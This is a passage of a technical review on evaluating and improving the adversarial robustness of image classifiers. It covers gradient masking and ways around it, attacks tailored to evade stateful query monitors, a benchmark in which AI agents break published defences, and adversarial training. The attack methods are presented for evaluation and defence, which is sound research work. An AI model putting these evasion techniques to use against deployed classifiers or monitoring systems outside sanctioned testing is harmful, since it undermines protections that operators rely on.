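| Model | No attack | PGD, usual loss | PGD, new loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
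| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| CIFAR-10, vanishing gradients | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| CIFAR-10, a defence from 2020 | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| Digits, certified | 98.4 | 95.3 | 94.9 | 96.8 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 96.4 |

On the 2020 defence, FAB failed on every image and Square Attack did better than any gradient attack. The gradient attacks fooled the model on 194 images that Square Attack missed, so the model's accuracy is lower against all the attacks combined than against any single one.

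Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 models without random components. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not a conclusive one.

Square Attack alone isn't enough to measure robustness. It overstated the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained model in the table by 9 points. On another CIFAR-10 model, it left 71.4% of images correctly classified, while the full set of attacks left 0.3%. Testers who have only score access can overestimate robustness in the same way, and testing more images won't correct the error.

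### RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to more than 120 image classifiers. It lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside its best known robust accuracy, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains. The second figure can be lower if someone has since found a stronger attack. RobustBench focuses mainly on measured rather than certified robustness, and invites people to submit better attacks.

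On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255, the adversarially trained model in the table dates from 2018 and scores 44.0%. A 2019 model trained with extra data scores 59.5%, according to RobustBench. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* page lists only three models, one from 2021 at 66.1% and two from 2023 at 70.7% and 71.1%, so 71.1% may not be the current record. Even at that level, an attacker can get a wrong answer on nearly three in ten images with changes most people would struggle to see.

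Developers can also tune their defences to a fixed test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* addresses a related weakness, the use of hand-picked attacks, by automatically searching for a good combination.

### Gradient masking

Rounding the inputs is one way to mask a model's gradients. Suppose the four-input classifier first rounds every input to the nearest 0.1, and the seed's inputs are already multiples of 0.1. Tiny changes have no effect, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack makes no progress. At ε = 0.16, however, each change rounds up to 0.2. The best sign pattern lowers the margin from 1.0 to −0.6, and two of the sixteen patterns flip the label, so random guessing would soon find one of them.

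Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give five signs of gradient masking:

- A black-box search succeeds more often than a gradient attack. The gradient attacker knows everything the black-box attacker does, so it should do at least as well.
- A one-step gradient attack does better than one that takes many steps.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries per image, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
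- A much larger ε barely raises the success rate.
- The attack fails on some images even with no limit on the change. With no limit, an attacker could replace the image completely, so success should reach 100%.

They also developed ways around it. If a step such as rounding blocks the gradient, the attacker runs the model normally but computes the gradient as if that step left its input unchanged. On the rounded classifier, this recovers the weights (2, −1, 3, −2) and finds the best pattern in one step. For a model with random components, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. If the gradient vanishes or explodes because a defence repeats a calculation many times, the attacker searches over a different set of variables that avoids the repeated calculation.

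Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. The attacks cut accuracy to 9% or less for six of these and to 55% for the seventh. For some defences, the researchers first removed adversarial training that the original had included. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 0.031.

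When a black-box attack beats every gradient attack on a model, it proves that the gradient attacks missed some adversarial examples, but the model may still have some robustness. Square Attack beat every gradient attack on eight of the nine digit classifiers that Croce and Hein tested, yet those eight still had robust accuracies of 83% to 94%.

The absence of these signs doesn't prove that a defence is free of gradient obfuscation either. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a complete test, although the signs don't cover every case. Its examples are defences that add random noise inside the network.

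Scores can similarly mislead a black-box search, for instance when a service rounds its probabilities. If a label-only attack beats a score-based one under the same limit, that suggests the scores are misleading the search.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Researchers now expect an adaptive evaluation, in which the tester studies how a defence works and designs an attack against it. Developers have good reason to ask someone else to do this. As Athalye and colleagues note, one successful attack breaks a defence, while its developers have to show that no attack works.

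Written guidance hasn't prevented faulty evaluations of defences. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) set out principles for testing defences, and *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives similar advice, such as trying random noise and tuning each attack's settings for the best result. In 2020, Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines could get their evaluations wrong. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis has shown more than thirty published defences to be ineffective.

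In an adaptive evaluation, a black-box tester might average repeated answers from a randomised model or make changes large enough to survive rounding, as GenAttack's did. The tester can also attack a substitute model that includes the same defence.

### Mistakes that change the ranking

Leaving failed runs out of query counts can make an attack look more efficient than it is. Suppose attack A succeeds on 50% of images with a median of 100 queries, and attack B succeeds on 95% with a median of 800. If both medians cover only successful runs, A looks eight times as efficient. But if the averages for successful runs are close to the medians and each failure counts as the full budget of 10,000 queries, A averages 5,050 queries and B 1,260. A graph of success rate against queries is better still, because it shows how the attacks compare at each budget, and A may be the better choice when only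 100 queries are allowed.

Testing on too few images gives an imprecise success rate. If an attack succeeds on 95 of 100 images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 98%. With 950 of 1,000, it narrows to between 93.5% and 96.2%. Two attacks are easier to compare on the same images, because only the images where they disagree matter. But if one attack succeeds on 95 images and the other on 90 of those same 95, all five disagreements favour the first attack, and a split that lopsided would still occur by chance one time in sixteen.

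Random tile patterns fooled Inception-v3 on 38% of images in the test by Meunier and colleagues, so a new search that reports 45% in that setting has added little. Readers can't know this unless the paper includes a random baseline with the same perturbation limit and query budget.

Researchers tend to spend more time tuning their own method than the ones they compare it with. The effect can be large even for a well-known attack. Over 43 models, Croce and Hein's automatic PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.0% with the usual loss and 48.5% with their new loss. Researchers could therefore make a new attack look about 5 points better by running the older attack with the usual loss.

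Comparing the best of five runs of one attack with a single run of another can make identical methods look very different. If each run of a random search has a 30% chance of fooling the model on each image, at least one of five independent runs will succeed on about 83% of images. A paper should count the extra runs towards the query total and report how much the success rate varies between runs.

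If the attack's success rate is still rising when the queries run out, the budget is too small, and the robust accuracy mostly reflects that limit. A success rate that has levelled off is more reassuring but can also mislead. Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss often stopped improving after a few steps, even though their automatic version of PGD could reach better values. Trying a different kind of attack is a better check than running the same one for longer.

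A report on a black-box test should therefore include:

1. The exact model version, any processing before or after it, and what each query returned.
2. The norm, ε and its scale, and whether the attack was targeted.
3. How many seeds the tester used and how they chose them.
4. Accuracy without an attack, attack success rate and robust accuracy, with confidence intervals.
5. Success rate at several query counts, with failed runs included.
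6. Results for random changes under the same limit and budget.
7. How the tester tuned every attack, including the older ones.
8. The number of runs and restarts, and the spread of results.
9. For a defended model, what the tester did to adapt the attack to the defence.
10. The share of the adversarial examples that people still gave the true label.

The fifth item matters most when the budget is small, and the ninth when the model looks unusually robust.

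### Defences that add randomness

Some defences add noise to each input or transform it at random, so the same image can get different labels, and a single wrong label is weak evidence that an attack succeeded. If a model labels an unchanged seed correctly 70% of the time, submitting it three times will produce at least one error 66% of the time. After stopping the search, the tester should submit the final image many more times and compare its error rate with the seed's.

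Randomness also makes the search harder, because a candidate's score may improve by luck. Croce and Hein therefore changed Square Attack to accept a step only if it improved the average of 20 model outputs. With 1,000 steps, that takes about 20,000 queries per image.

On one randomised CIFAR-10 classifier, Square Attack lowered accuracy only from 82.4% to 78.6%, while AutoAttack with averaged gradients lowered it to 45.6%. The classifier's random noise seems to have hidden adversarial examples from the black-box search far more than it removed them, although Square Attack also ran for fewer steps than in the standard test.

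Early evaluations of randomised models often overstated their protection because they didn't average over enough of the randomness. Croce and Hein ran nine tests of such models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers every time. The difference was more than 10 points in seven of the nine tests, and the largest drop was from 47.6% to 9.9%.

### Defences that watch for similar queries

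A black-box search submits many near-copies of one image. A stateful defence stores recent queries and looks for such suspicious series. It doesn't change the classifier, and it doesn't protect against an adversarial example that works on the first try.

Ali, Azad and colleagues retested three stateful defences in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. OARS, an attack that adjusts its queries to avoid detection, had a reported success rate of 0% against all three.

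Two defenses that analyze queries failed against ordinary Square Attack under an L∞ limit. GWAD, which looks at the pattern of changes between queries, let the attack succeed on 99.8% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.05 and 63.8% at ε = 0.01. QPA, which groups similar queries into graphs, held the attack's success rate to 1.0% under an L2 limit, but to only 32.5% under L∞ at ε = 0.05. Changing one attack setting raised the L∞ rate to 59.5%. QPA's original tests had mostly used L2.

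AdvQDet was more robust. Square Attack succeeded on 4.5% of images, all on the first query, before there was a series of queries to detect. Ali and colleagues then built an attack that makes successive queries look less alike to the monitor. It succeeded on 39% of 200 images after ten runs at ε = 0.05, the limit in AdvQDet's original evaluation. They also report a 75.5% success rate, but that took 22 runs and an ε of up to 0.09, so it is a weaker test of the original claim.

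Monitors did well in the first evaluations partly because the evaluations tested attacks that the monitors already recognized. The evaluations also left out restarts. A monitor has limited memory and has to clear it from time to time, so an attacker can try again later. A fair test should therefore count success over several runs.

False alarms need measuring as well. The defence AdvQDet returns a stored answer when a new query looks too much like an earlier one. On photographs of traffic signs, it mistook 73% of the tested 80 km/h signs for repeats of a different kind of sign, even at the less sensitive of two settings. A test on varied photographs would not reveal this problem, because it appears only when legitimate inputs resemble one another.

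Combining the two kinds of defence helped. Randomly cropping each image before AdvQDet cut the tailored attack's success from 75.5% to 49.0% in the hardest setting. The protection was weaker against an attacker who could make more queries. With cropping in place at ε = 0.05, a version of the attack with a much larger query budget raised the success of a single run from 11% to 17%.

### Large comparisons, and whether AI can do the work

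Comparing attacks across papers is unreliable when every paper uses its own models, images and budgets. BlackboxBench, a public benchmark of black-box attacks, runs query-based and transfer attacks in a shared code base to address this. Brunner compared targets instead, using one strong black-box attack on neural networks, older computer-vision methods and a range of published defences. Brunner found that none of the classifiers was completely robust and many defences didn't help, but a few made a clear difference. The attack also worked on commercial cloud services.

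In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluation in the wider field is getting harder. With an image classifier, the tester knows what counts as an error, how large a change is allowed and how to compute the score. But large language models have no single task with a right answer, attackers can write almost anything, and companies update their models without notice. Rando and colleagues add that researchers haven't solved robustness to small perturbations even in the simpler setting, and that many tests of it still lack rigour. The survey by Dong and colleagues also lists reliable evaluation as an open problem for evolutionary methods.

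AI agents could make adaptive evaluation much less work. *AutoAdvExBench* gives an agent the code of a defence and 1,000 images, and the agent must produce adversarial versions without changing any image by more than a set limit. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones written as exercises. A defence counts as broken if the agent cuts its accuracy to less than half the original level.

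| Agent | Exercises broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The last two rows come from the later conference version, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, July 2025). Agents have become far better at long programming tasks since then, so 37% is probably much too low for current agents.

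The agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to run on an image and return probabilities. It obtained gradients for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13, and broke 11 with a multi-step attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. Giving an agent the paper describing the defence didn't help, and sometimes made it do worse.

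Most of these failures were ordinary software problems, not signs of a good defence. A black-box search needs only the first of the four steps, so the agent could have started one on all 31 defences it got running, including the nine for which it never obtained a gradient. Carlini and colleagues designed the benchmark to test white-box attacks, and they list as a limitation that searches without gradients can often break a defence by themselves. At the reported cost of $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, developers could afford to have an agent try both kinds of attack before they publish.

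## Training on the examples found

A developer who has found adversarial examples can train the model on them with their correct labels. Most adversarial training instead makes new examples from the model's gradients at every training step, mainly because black-box search would take far more computation.

### The gradient-based standard

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

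min over θ of E[ max over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L is the loss, and E is the average over images x with labels y. The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images that the attack produces. On CIFAR-10, one training step with ε = 8/255 goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and move each to a random point within the limit.
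2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each image, move every colour value by two brightness steps in the direction that raises the loss, and clip the result to the limit. Do this seven times.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the perturbed images with respect to θ, using the correct labels, and update the model.

The next pass through the data starts from new random points and attacks the updated model, so the examples keep up with it.

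The four-input classifier with weights (2, −1, 3, −2) illustrates the third step. At ε = 0.13, the worst perturbation lowers the seed's margin to −0.04, which gives the correct class a probability of 0.49. With the usual loss and a learning rate of 1, the part of the update due to the perturbation moves every weight towards zero by 0.51 × 0.13, or 0.066. This reduces the sum of the weights' absolute values from 8 to 7.73, so a perturbation of the same ε can lower the margin less. The rest of the update raises the seed's own margin, as in ordinary training.

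Danskin's theorem implies that the gradient at the worst perturbation can be used to reduce the worst-case loss. Its conditions don't quite hold for deep networks, because the networks aren't smooth and the attack finds only an approximate maximum, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss fell steadily anyway.

Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. A seven-step attack computed on the network itself reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. Transferred examples did less damage. Accuracy was 64.2% when the same attack was computed on a separately trained robust copy, and 86.0% when it was computed on an ordinarily trained copy. A tester who used only an ordinary substitute would therefore have missed nearly all of the network's vulnerability to this attack.

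### Why black-box search stays out of the loop

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and GenAttack needed a median of 804 queries per successful attack on it. Searching from every image in each of 100 passes through the data would therefore take about 4 billion model evaluations. A gradient attack with ten steps per image would take 50 million over the same 100 passes, each with a backward pass. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward one, so the search would still need about 27 times as much computation as the gradient attack.

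The figure of 804 is for targeted attacks on an undefended network. Untargeted searches could take fewer queries. At Square Attack's average of 147, the total would fall to 735 million. But the searches would get longer as the model became more robust. If half of them failed after 10,000 queries each, the failures alone would take 25 billion queries. Searches like these also stop at the first wrong label, while training benefits from the highest loss within the perturbation limit.

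The difference is larger on ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes a recent recipe with three gradient steps per image and 300 passes through the data for the larger networks, or about 1.2 billion gradient steps in total. At GenAttack's ImageNet median of 11,081 queries per image, the same schedule would take 4.3 trillion queries.

Anyone training a model normally has its gradients, so there is little reason to spend the extra computation on black-box search. Search makes more sense when the developer runs it once and reuses the results, or when gradient-based methods can't produce a valid input.

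### Adding a fixed batch

Searching from each CIFAR-10 training image only once would take about 40 million queries, a hundredth of the earlier total. But the examples would be aimed at the old model.

Alzantot and colleagues used their genetic attack to make 1,000 adversarial film reviews from the training set, added them to the 25,000 originals, and retrained the classifier from scratch. The new classifier labelled nearly all the added reviews correctly but was no more robust on the test set.

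"Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples" reports that adding 1,000 adversarial reviews to the training data did not make the sentiment model more robust, and attributes this to the variety of perturbations that the attack can find. The batch may also have been too small, since the added reviews made up less than 4% of the total. The experiment was preliminary and can't separate the two explanations. A much larger batch would have been slow to make, because a successful attack took 43.5 seconds on average. At that rate, 1,000 reviews take 12 hours and all 25,000 take almost 13 days.

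Retraining can also replace one weakness with another, as with the two four-input classifiers that were equally fragile but failed on different perturbations. A developer should therefore run a new search against the retrained model. If the search still finds adversarial examples, the developer can add them to the training data and repeat the cycle.

Training on fixed changes works better when they cover most of the changes the model will encounter. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) added semi-transparent geometric masks to half of the ImageNet training images and fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on them. Three passes through the data greatly improved accuracy on masked images. The improvement carried over to masks with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not to masks in new colours.

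### Borrowing examples from other models

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) generated adversarial examples from fixed, pretrained networks as well as from the model being trained. For each batch, they picked one of these networks at random and replaced half of the images with examples made by a one-step gradient attack on it. Because the pretrained networks don't change, a developer can compute their gradients once and store them.

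The method addresses a problem with training on one-step attacks. A model can reduce its loss on them by becoming robust, or by bending its loss surface near each image so that the gradient points in a poor direction for the attack. Bending its own loss surface doesn't weaken examples generated from another network. The table gives error rates on ImageNet for Inception-v3, at a perturbation limit of 16/256. The last column shows the highest error rate from a set of attacks transferred from networks not used in training.

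| Training examples | Clean images | One-step attack on the model itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Plus its own one-step examples | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Plus examples from two other networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |

The second model looks the most robust against a direct one-step attack, yet transferred examples fool it more often, a sign of gradient masking. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient raised the model's error from 26.6% to 64.8%.

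A larger network trained on adversarial examples made on other models won the first round of a 2017 defence competition. The attackers submitted examples without querying the defences, the situation this training prepares for. The training gives little protection against an attacker who can query the model. GenAttack succeeded on 95% of images against a network trained this way, although ZOO, a slower attack that estimates gradients, succeeded on only 6%. Tramèr and colleagues also say that their models remained vulnerable to multi-step attacks by someone with the weights.

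### Text, where a gradient doesn't give a word

A shifted word embedding rarely matches a real word, so adversarial training examples for text have to come from a search over words. Gradients can guide that search.

Guided searches take little enough compute to be practical for small models. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combines four kinds of training example, including word swaps chosen using gradients. Training a search model the size of BERT took about 20 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. For a model with 3 billion parameters, training took about 36 chip-hours, and the most demanding robustness test took another 24.

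### Robust only to the attack used in training

Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step examples at a large ε had no robustness to multi-step attacks. Adding a random first step doesn't always fix this. Tramèr and colleagues trained a digit classifier this way, and it got over 90% accuracy on the same kind of example but only 18.0% under a 20-step attack. Developers can avoid this problem by training with several steps and testing with kinds of attack not used in training, including a black-box search.

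Training a classifier to resist changes measured in one norm can also make it less robust in another. Suppose training turns the four-input classifier into one with weights (7, 0, 0, 0) and the same margin of 1.0. The smallest successful L∞ change rises from 0.125 to 0.143, but the smallest successful L2 change falls from 0.236 to 0.143, so the new classifier is more robust in L∞ and less robust in L2. Alzantot and colleagues cite several studies in which networks trained by the standard method were less robust under measures other than the one used in training.

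The protection may also fail just above the training limit. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell sharply once ε went a little above the 0.3 used in training. A developer should therefore test at several limits and under more than one norm, and train on every kind of change that matters, such as the weather and background edits described earlier.

### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report the models' accuracy on clean images, but not the accuracy the same networks would have had with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides that comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. The gaps below are averages in percentage points.

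| Test | Clean accuracy of robust models | Gap to the same or a similar network | Gap to the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 87.5% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 91.8% | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 66.6% | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 73.1% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The accuracy gap between a robust model and an ordinary model with the same or a similar network is the better estimate of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models often have newer designs. The estimate is still rough. About half the matches use a related network, and counting only exact matches lowers the CIFAR-100 gap from 17.5 to 14.0. Some robust models also trained on extra data, which could hide part of the reduction.

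Whether robust training is worth the lost accuracy on clean images depends partly on how many inputs are attacks. The network used by Mądry and colleagues scored 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training and 87.3% with robust training. If the ordinary version gets every attacked image wrong and the robust one gets 45.8% right, the robust one makes fewer mistakes only when more than about 15% of inputs are attacks. For the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's data, with 93.6% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy, the threshold is about 7%, even against an ordinary model that scores 99.5% on clean images. In a security filter, the loss may be worth accepting at a much lower attack rate, because one successful attack can do more harm than many ordinary errors.

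Combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one can reduce the loss of accuracy. Among the CIFAR-10 L∞ models, one such hybrid came closest to the best ordinary model, with a gap of 4.3 points.

### Robustness that fades during training

Ordinary networks usually keep improving, or at least don't get worse, with long training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks' robustness on new images peaks and then falls, even as the networks improve on the training images. They called this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the peak came just after the first planned cut in the learning rate, halfway through a 200-epoch run.

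| Test | Robust accuracy at its best | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers, L∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is to save the model regularly and keep the version that does best under attack. With this change, the standard method matched TRADES, a newer method that had looked like a substantial advance. Rice and colleagues found that TRADES also lost robustness when they ran it to the end. They tried penalties on large weights and several kinds of data augmentation, and none on its own did better than stopping early. Adding unlabelled images sometimes gave a better model, but results varied widely from one epoch to the next.

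The developer should choose the version using images outside both the training set and the final test set. The best figures in the table come from the test set, so they are slightly optimistic. This check takes little compute, because ten gradient steps on 1,000 images take 10,000 passes through the network, compared with about 400,000 for one epoch of the standard CIFAR-10 recipe.

### Evolving attackers and models together

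Co-evolution maintains a population of attacks and a population of models, and scores each against the other. An attack's fitness is the number of current models it fools. A model's fitness is its accuracy under the current attacks, usually combined with its accuracy on clean inputs.

The two populations can cycle. At ε = 0.13, the perturbation with signs (−, +, −, +) fools the classifier with weights (2, −1, 3, −2) but not the one with weights (2, 1, 3, 2). Lowering all four inputs fools only the second classifier. If the first attack is common, selection favours the second classifier. The second attack then becomes common, and selection favours the first classifier again. Both populations keep adapting, but neither classifier is harder to fool than the other.

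Keeping old attacks and testing every model against all of them breaks this particular cycle, because each classifier then fails one test. Gradient-based adversarial training avoids the problem more directly by searching for the worst perturbation within the limit, whether or not it is in a population. Co-evolution also takes a lot of compute when each new model needs its own training run.

Dong and colleagues describe co-evolution as a natural way to model attackers and defenders that adapt to each other. Their leading examples involve interacting agents and language models, so they provide little evidence on whether co-evolution beats ordinary adversarial training for image classifiers. The researchers also describe using evolution to choose a defender's training data, training strategy or network design.

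### NERO-Net

Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, evolved the design of a network instead of its weights. They wanted designs that resist attacks without adversarial training, so every candidate got 10 to 30 minutes of ordinary training on CIFAR-10. The search started from NSGA-Net, an existing evolved network, and produced four new candidates in each of 100 generations. Its fitness function was

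F = 17CA / (C + 16A)

where C is accuracy on clean images and A is the share of correctly classified images that survive a one-step attack at 8/255. The best candidate had C = 0.875 and A = 0.333, for a fitness of 0.798. At that point, ten more percentage points of clean accuracy would raise the fitness by 0.077, and ten more points of A would raise it by only 0.027. The search therefore had a fairly weak incentive to improve robustness.

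Valentim and colleagues then trained the winning design for longer, with and without adversarial training. The table compares it with NSGA-Net. The attack columns cover only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | One-step attack | 20-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-Net, ordinary | 95.6% | 39.7% | 0.0% | not run |
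| NERO-Net, ordinary | 93.5% | 47.9% | 0.1% | not run |
| NSGA-Net, adversarial | 84.9% | 64.9% | 50.8% | 47.1% |
| NERO-Net, adversarial | 84.1% | 60.1% | 44.7% | 40.4% |

Evolution made the network more resistant to the one-step attack used in the fitness function, but a stronger attack still fooled it almost every time. Valentim and colleagues acknowledge this. They chose the one-step attack because a stronger one would have given every candidate a score near zero, leaving selection no basis for choosing between them. A multi-step attack with a smaller ε might have avoided both problems.

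After adversarial training, NERO-Net's robust accuracy over all test images was 34.0%, compared with about 40% for the original network it evolved from. The abstract gives NERO-Net's overall accuracy as up to 40%, but that figure excludes images the network misclassified before the attack. NERO-Net also has nearly eight times as many parameters as the original network. Valentim and colleagues suggest that a network this large needs a different training schedule, which they haven't yet tested with adversarial training.

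The evolved design did better under an L2 limit of 0.5. It kept 71.0% of its correct answers, compared with 60.8% for NSGA-Net, in a shorter test that used two of AutoAttack's four attacks. It had this advantage even though the search never used L2 attacks, but the result comes from a single evolved design.

### What data, size and compute now buy

Large-scale training has raised robust accuracy considerably. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a model adversarially from the start on DataComp-1B, a set of about a billion captioned web images. The model matches images with descriptions, so it can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labels. It classified 74.8% of clean photographs correctly, and 60.0% under attack at 4/255. The best earlier robust model of this type, trained normally and then adapted on ImageNet, scored 74.9% and 42.5%.

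The new model is also larger and takes more detailed images, so we can't attribute the whole gain of 17.5 points to the extra data. Wang and colleagues say that adversarial training often adds five to ten times the compute of ordinary training. They saved some compute by starting with small images and two gradient steps, then moving to larger images and up to four steps.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) estimates that the adversarial training compute needed to bring attack success below 10% grows as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, for text classifiers built from the Pythia family of language models. A model ten times as large would need about four times as much (plausible range 2.6 to 6 times). The compute for the original training grows faster, so adversarial training takes a smaller share of the total as models grow. The estimate covers one model family, and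 the training recipe varied with model size.

Zimmerli and colleagues measured how scale affects robustness without adversarial training. They tested 36 image models on masks, added objects, colour shifts, blur and artistic styles. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a 3.2-point drop in attack success, and a tenfold increase in model size with a 13.4-point drop. Larger models are usually trained on more data, but when the two effects were separated, model size accounted for 12.5 points and data for only 0.5. The image changes were visible and weren't optimized against the models, so these results don't predict resistance to a search within a small ε.

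A 2024 study of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with large amounts of synthetic data found that robustness rises with both model and dataset size but levels off near 90%. Part of the remaining error comes from perturbed images that people also misread. More training can't fix these errors, because the perturbation has changed what the image shows.
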